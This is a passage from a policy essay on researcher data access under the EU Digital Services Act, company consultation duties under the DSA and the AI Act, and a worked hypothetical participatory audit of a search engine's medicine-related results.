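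Vetted access became usable in late October 2025, when the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050 began to apply. Platforms must now publish catalogues of their data and may suggest how researchers should access it, but these suggestions do not bind the coordinators. A coordinator has about 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

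### The record so far

Researchers had filed 49 applications for vetted access to data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that none had yet led to access. In a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that coordinators had still approved none by mid-September.

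Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the refusals in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026. Their application failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that they were eligible researchers, although they worked full-time at universities. They had submitted documents in a language that was not official in Ireland.

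The applicants attribute their refusal mainly to their own mistakes. They prepared the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure under Irish law, and they applied before much of the guidance existed. Those mistakes explain one refusal, but none of the 49 applications had been approved after almost seven months, which suggests that the procedure itself is also slow.

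Requests for public data have had more success, though results vary widely by platform. Available tracking suggests that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Some of this information comes from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, where researchers voluntarily report the outcomes of their requests. Like other crowdsourced reports, the tracker may overrepresent people with grievances. The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress on access to public data.

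Researchers and platforms also disagree about what researchers can request. The law never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms tend to interpret it narrowly as anonymised, aggregated datasets. A researcher who wants to know why TikTok keeps showing a teenager the same kind of video may need its moderation guidelines or recommender code instead.

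Published code can also leave important gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's published recommender code backwards from the posts a user sees to the parts that select and rank them. They found 13 places where the live system depends on something X did not publish, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. Vetted access may extend to such components, but no approved request has yet tested this.

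### Community groups, and the AI Act

Researchers at non-profit organisations and associations can use the public-data route, so a digital rights group can use it without a university. The group still has to meet the conditions on security and funding. A group of parents worried about TikTok would struggle to meet these conditions, and public posts would not show the parents what their children see.

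Vetted access suits institutions much better than community groups. The DSA's recitals allow for civil society organisations that carry out scientific research, but Weller described the route as open only to academic institutions. Applicants need data management plans and data protection assessments, must meet strict security standards, and must apply separately for each platform. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Most community groups would realistically have to find a university partner or ask members to donate their own data.

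The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Dai and colleagues cite the AI Act's Article 85, which lets people complain to an authority, and Article 87, which protects whistleblowers, as examples of individual reporting, but neither requires anyone to combine the complaints or let researchers examine them. The closest provision is the Code of Practice's access for outside evaluators, who must meet the company's own criteria. Researchers will be able to use Article 40 for ChatGPT, or at least its search function, from the end of December 2026.

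Researchers have no such right to data about a CV tool. Rejected applicants could each ask the employer for their own data under the GDPR and pool the answers. If 200 did, they might discover that applicants with career breaks consistently ranked lower. But they would first have to find each other, and they would still not know how the tool had ranked everyone else.

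## Could users' findings count in a legal risk assessment?

Companies can already use users' findings in a legal risk assessment, but mostly at their own discretion. Neither law clearly requires them to look for such findings or respond to them. Most of the wording on participation is in the recitals, which create no duties.

### What the laws provide

| Provision | Binding? | Role for users and other outsiders |
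|---|---|---|
| DSA, Recital 90 | No | Companies "should" involve users, affected groups, experts and civil society "where appropriate" |
| DSA, Article 34 | Yes | None mentioned, but companies must assess risks "diligently" |
| DSA, Article 37 | Yes | The audit report must list the third parties consulted |
| DSA, Article 42 | Yes | Companies must publish information about their consultations "where applicable" |
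| AI Act, Recital 96 | No | Deployers "could involve" affected groups, experts and civil society |
| AI Act, Article 27 | From December 2027 | Some deployers must identify the affected groups, but need not ask them anything |
| AI Act, Article 72 | In practice, from December 2027 | Providers must collect data, which may come from deployers or "other sources" |

Recital 90 of the DSA comes close to describing a participatory audit. Under it, very large services should test their assumptions with the people most affected by the risks and by the measures against them, using methods such as surveys, focus groups and round tables. The measures can also cause harm. For example, a search engine that hid every page about overdoses might protect some people but fail a parent whose child had just swallowed paracetamol.

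A company that consulted nobody has nothing to publish, which weakens the duty to publish. The European Commission also describes the duty as covering consultations "with external experts", although Article 42 contains no such limit. A company that relied on this description might leave out a focus group of patients.

The audit rules give Recital 90 some force because auditors must judge whether a company tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. A company that skipped this step risks a worse audit result. Liesenfeld, in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, finds no explicit duty on a company to "comply or explain" when researchers discover a risk it missed, and notes that auditors may use such research but don't have to.

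Users' best legal argument rests on the word "diligently" in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. A company can hardly call its assessment diligent if it ignored good evidence of a risk. The Temu decision suggests that the Commission agrees, but the evidence in that case included product tests. Workshop participants' opinions of a results page would be weaker evidence.

The AI Act is looser, since deployers "could involve" outsiders when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, particularly in the public sector (European Commission, *Recital 96*). A town council that uses the CV tool to hire gardeners could ask parents returning to work what worries them, or it could complete the assessment without consulting anyone. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, warns of a "tick box culture". ENNHRI (2025),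 a network of European human rights institutions, wants the assessment to require meaningful engagement throughout. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory procedure that deployers could follow, but the Act does not require it.

Article 72 may be more useful to affected people, because it lets monitoring data come from "other sources" besides deployers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*). If a union sent the CV tool's provider 200 well-documented cases of rejected applicants with career breaks, the provider would struggle to dismiss them as irrelevant.

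### How far companies consult people

Companies often involve outsiders for reasons other than preventing harm. Rezk and colleagues report that Kallina and colleagues (2025), whose survey showed how rarely developers involve the public, argue that the main reasons are commercial. For example, a search company might invite people to test a new results page because it wants them to search more. The testers could still find real faults, but the company would have little reason to invite people who had stopped using the service, or to check whether the testers came away with false beliefs.

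There seems to be no published count of how many companies describe consultations in their DSA reports. The best evidence comes from people the companies might have consulted. For *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) held a workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 participants, including campaigners and researchers, and supplemented it with 21 interviews. Participants rated lobbying the platforms as the least useful of six ways to influence how platforms manage risks. Those who had followed the first risk assessments closely saw little meaningful consultation and described some of the consultation that took place as "box-checking".

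Several people told Correia de Carvalho and Griffin that platforms had seemed interested in their research but never said whether they used it. Platforms also sent junior or public relations staff to meetings, and these staff could say little about how the company assessed its risks. Some participants still valued the meetings as a way to get information from companies.

The researchers chose participants for variety, mostly from people working on online hate and abuse. They did not interview the platforms, which may have used some advice without telling anyone. But a company that wants credit for consulting people can easily tell them what it did with their advice. In a joint statement published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2024), civil society campaigners asked platforms to disclose whom they consulted, when and how, and what they changed as a result.

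Access to regulators is also uneven. Well-funded groups with contacts in Brussels found it easier to reach the Commission than grassroots groups and a content moderators' union, even though moderators see harmful posts all day. One interviewee had heard that the Commission did not want "anecdotal evidence". Small groups of users mostly produce anecdotes, so they need a way to turn these into evidence a regulator can use. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) found it unclear how even professional researchers' work would inform the platforms' assessments.

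### A worked audit of a search engine

Suppose a company runs a search engine with 60 million monthly users in the EU and wants to know whether its results about medicines are dangerous. Article 34 covers public health, so the question belongs in the company's risk assessment. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

The company's yearly DSA auditor should commission the workshops, and the company should pay for them as part of the audit. The company could run them itself, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

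The organisers recruit 50 people, ten in each of five countries with different languages. They look for people who take medicine every day, people who care for a relative, and people who find medical language hard to read. They also record who is missing. The organisers could visit a few people who are too ill to travel, since they may depend on the search engine more than anyone who attends.

Before seeing any results, participants write down what they expect from a search about medicines. Each group then turns its main concern into a test that different people would apply in the same way. For example, a search fails if any of the first five results tells readers to stop a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor or pharmacist. A pharmacist checks that the test would not penalise correct advice, such as what to do during a severe allergic reaction. If some participants want official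 leaflets at the top and others prefer patients' forums, the organisers record both views.

Each person runs 20 different searches, for a total of 1,000. Ten are the person's own questions, and ten are chosen at random from real searches about medicines in their language, with personal details removed. The company has to supply the pool of searches, but under the audit rules that Sekwenz and colleagues quote, it may not interfere with the auditor's sample.

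The software saves the wording, time, language and location of each search, and the whole results page, because the ranking may change overnight. Participants write down what they notice before discussing it. They also write down what they would have done next, because a dangerous page matters more if three people would have followed its advice. Participants can delete any search that reveals too much about their health.

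The organisers also add 20 saved pages with known faults. They warn participants that some pages are fake and say which ones at the end, so that nobody leaves believing bad advice. Suppose participants notice the faults in four of the 20.

**Replication by experts.** Two pharmacists independently judge each reported page, without knowing who reported it. Technicians repeat the search from several accounts to see whether the fault depends on the user's history or location. The experts then apply the test to a new random sample of 10,000 searches. If 50 fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 0.7%.

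The auditor includes the confirmed fault in the audit report and recommends a remedy. The company then has a month to reply. A useful reply would identify the cause (for instance, that the ranking favours pages that repeat a medicine's name) and give a date for the repair. This process doesn't apply if the auditor's opinion is entirely positive.

**Repeating the audit.** After the company changes the ranking, the experts test a different set of 10,000 searches, so the company cannot pass by fixing only the pages it has already seen. If failures fall from 50 to 20, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A new group of participants looks for problems the repair may have caused, such as the search engine hiding honest pages about side effects.

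The output of each step fits into an existing legal document. The table also shows where similar findings about a high-risk system, such as the council's CV tool, would belong once those rules apply.

| Output | DSA document | AI Act document |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part and who was missing | Information on consultations (Article 42), auditor's list of third parties (Article 37) | Affected groups in the impact assessment (Article 27) |
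| Standards and tests | Risk assessment (Article 34) | Risk management records (Article 9) |
| Sampled tasks, saved pages and notes | Supporting documents (Article 34) | Post-market monitoring data (Article 72) |
| Confirmed faults and their estimated rate | Risk assessment (Article 34), audit report (Article 37) | Monitoring analysis (Article 72), incident report if serious (Article 73) |
| Company's reply | Audit implementation report (Article 37) | Record of corrective action (Article 20) |
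| Results of the repeat | Next risk assessment and audit report | Updated risk management records and impact assessment |

The company must keep its supporting documents for at least three years, but has to show them only to regulators who ask. Participants should therefore have a written right to publish their own findings.

### What 1,000 searches can show

Suppose that 0.5% of searches about medicines contain the fault. A single search has a 99.5% chance of being free of it. The chance of meeting the fault at least once in several independent searches is:

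1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Here p is the share of searches with the fault and n is the number of searches. But people can encounter a fault without noticing it. If they notice only one in five faults, p falls from 0.005 to 0.001.

| Searches | Chance of meeting at least one fault | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 65% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

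The first row corresponds to 21 people, the number who took part in the Glasgow workshops, running ten searches each. They would probably encounter the fault, but there is an 81% chance that none of them would notice it. If they reported no problems, the company could not reasonably conclude that its results were safe.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If all 21 people ran the same ten searches and saw the same results, the first figure would fall from 65% to about 5%.

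Splitting the searches among languages causes a similar problem. If 1,000 searches are divided equally among five languages, each gets 200. If the fault occurs only in Estonian results, at the same rate of 0.5%, the Estonian group has an 18% chance of noticing it. A company that wants to protect people in small countries needs a larger share of the searches there than those countries' share of its users.

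These are chances of detecting a fault, not estimates of how common it is. Suppose the 50 participants report exactly one fault in 1,000 searches. If they notice one in five occurrences of the fault, the chance of this result is 27% whether the fault affects 0.2% of searches or 1%. The participants' choice of questions adds more uncertainty, because someone worried about heart medicine may search for the topics on which the search engine does badly.

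*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes the same limit in reports from a much larger group. The number of Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released a new model in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the growth almost as it happened, but they could not have known how common such use was without data on everyone's use.

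The pharmacists' random sample fills this gap because it reflects what people search for. Repeating the workshops would be a poor way to measure the repair, because if the true fault rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, the expected number of faults participants noticed in 1,000 searches would fall only from 1 to 0.4.

### Objections and replies

Volunteers don't have to represent the public if their job is to find faults and the experts measure how common those faults are. Recital 90 also refers to the groups most affected, who are rarely a cross-section of users. Even a random sample won't help if the experts test the wrong things. If nobody involved cares for a person with dementia, the experts may never test whether the results confuse someone who asks the same question five times a day.

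A company could also get useful safety work for free, so participants should be paid, as they were by the Glasgow researchers. Payment should not depend on how many faults they find, or they may start reporting trivial ones. The auditor should pay them, so that they don't feel they have to please the company. Pay also affects who can take part, since Correia de Carvalho and Griffin found that a lack of money for travel and research keeps some groups out.

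Consultation for show is harder to prevent. A company could hold a workshop, publicise it and leave its ranking unchanged. If it publishes the participants' standards and findings beside its reply, readers can at least see what it ignored, but a company that doesn't fear bad publicity might carry on anyway.

Interest groups could try to manipulate the audit too. A firm that sells herbal remedies might send ten people to report every page that criticises them. The organisers should ask participants to declare their interests, and the pharmacists would reject false reports. True but selective reports are harder to deal with. A campaign that sends 40 accurate complaints about one medicine may draw attention away from a worse problem that nobody is campaigning about. The random half of the searches limits this, because participants cannot choose those topics.

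Some participants disagree in good faith. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin deliberately included groups that wanted platforms to remove more hate speech and groups that feared for free expression. The number of participants on each side cannot settle such a disagreement, because the organisers chose who took part. An audit can test both standards and show the company what each side would lose under the other's standard.

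Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse this kind of audit. Participants do not need the ranking code, because they look at results pages that anyone could see. Secrecy becomes relevant when the company explains the cause of a fault, because a detailed explanation could help spammers. The company can give the details to the auditor and the regulators and publish a shorter version.

The cost depends mainly on the experts. Paying 50 participants €60 each costs €3,000. If experts spend two minutes checking each of 10,000 searches, they need about 333 hours, which costs €20,000 at €60 an hour. With organisers, translation and rooms, the audit might cost €100,000. That is less than a fifth of a cent for each of the search engine's 60 million users, but a patients' charity could not afford it. A small firm that makes a CV tool might not be able to afford it either, so it could share an audit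 with its competitors or test fewer tasks.

The most serious objection is that a company can do all this and then ignore the result. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin report that legal experts generally agree that Articles 34 and 35 are too flexible for individuals to enforce, so participants could not easily go to court. Using the yearly auditor helps, but the auditor can leave the users' findings out of its recommendations, and the company can reject the recommendations it receives.

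### Voluntary and binding options

| Option | New law needed? | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forms ask whom the company consulted | No | Silence becomes visible | One token meeting may be enough |
| Companies promise in a code of conduct to answer findings | No | Auditors check the promise | Companies can refuse to sign |
| Duty to consult affected groups | Yes | Every company must hold consultations | Companies can still ignore the advice |
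| Duty to answer confirmed findings | Yes | Companies must give reasons for refusing | Bad reasons may go unpunished |
| Duty to fix confirmed faults | Yes | The service has to change | Participants' standards become binding rules |

The quickest improvements need no new law. The AI Office could include a question about consultation in its questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments, and the Commission could include one in its guidance on monitoring plans. Neither question would force anyone to consult, but a council that had to report consulting nobody might decide to speak to a few people first.

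A code of conduct could go further. Under Article 45 of the DSA, the Commission can invite civil society groups to help write a code when significant risks affect several very large services. Joining is voluntary, but the yearly audit covers any commitments a company makes under the code. If a search engine committed to answering every confirmed finding within a month, its auditor would have to check whether it had done so.

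Regulators can also give outsiders a permanent role. Germany's DSA coordinator has a standing civil society committee, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 150* describes an advisory forum for the AI Act that includes civil society. Such bodies can raise neglected topics, but they advise regulators and cannot make a company explain a bad results page.

Among the binding options, a duty to consult would add the least. Companies already hold meetings that participants find useless, and a legal requirement could produce more of them. A duty to fix every confirmed fault would require too much, because experts can confirm that a page fails the participants' test even when the test itself is wrong. If a group of 50 people objected to every page that questions a vaccine, this duty would let them decide what millions of users can find.

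A duty to answer is a better compromise, because the company would keep control of its service but would have to respond. To be workable, the duty should cover only findings that come from groups that disclose their funding and that an independent expert has reproduced. National coordinators could certify bodies to check the findings, as they already certify the bodies that settle disputes about removed posts. The company would then have a month to accept the finding or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

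Having to answer users' confirmed findings would be a modest burden for a very large service. If 100 groups each sent 20 a year, the company would have to write 2,000 answers, or about eight per working day. This duty would also be much easier to enforce than the duty to assess risks diligently, because a court or regulator can see whether an answer arrived on time. It would still be difficult to judge whether the answer is any good, but a published refusal would give the next auditor, and possibly the Commission, something specific to examine.
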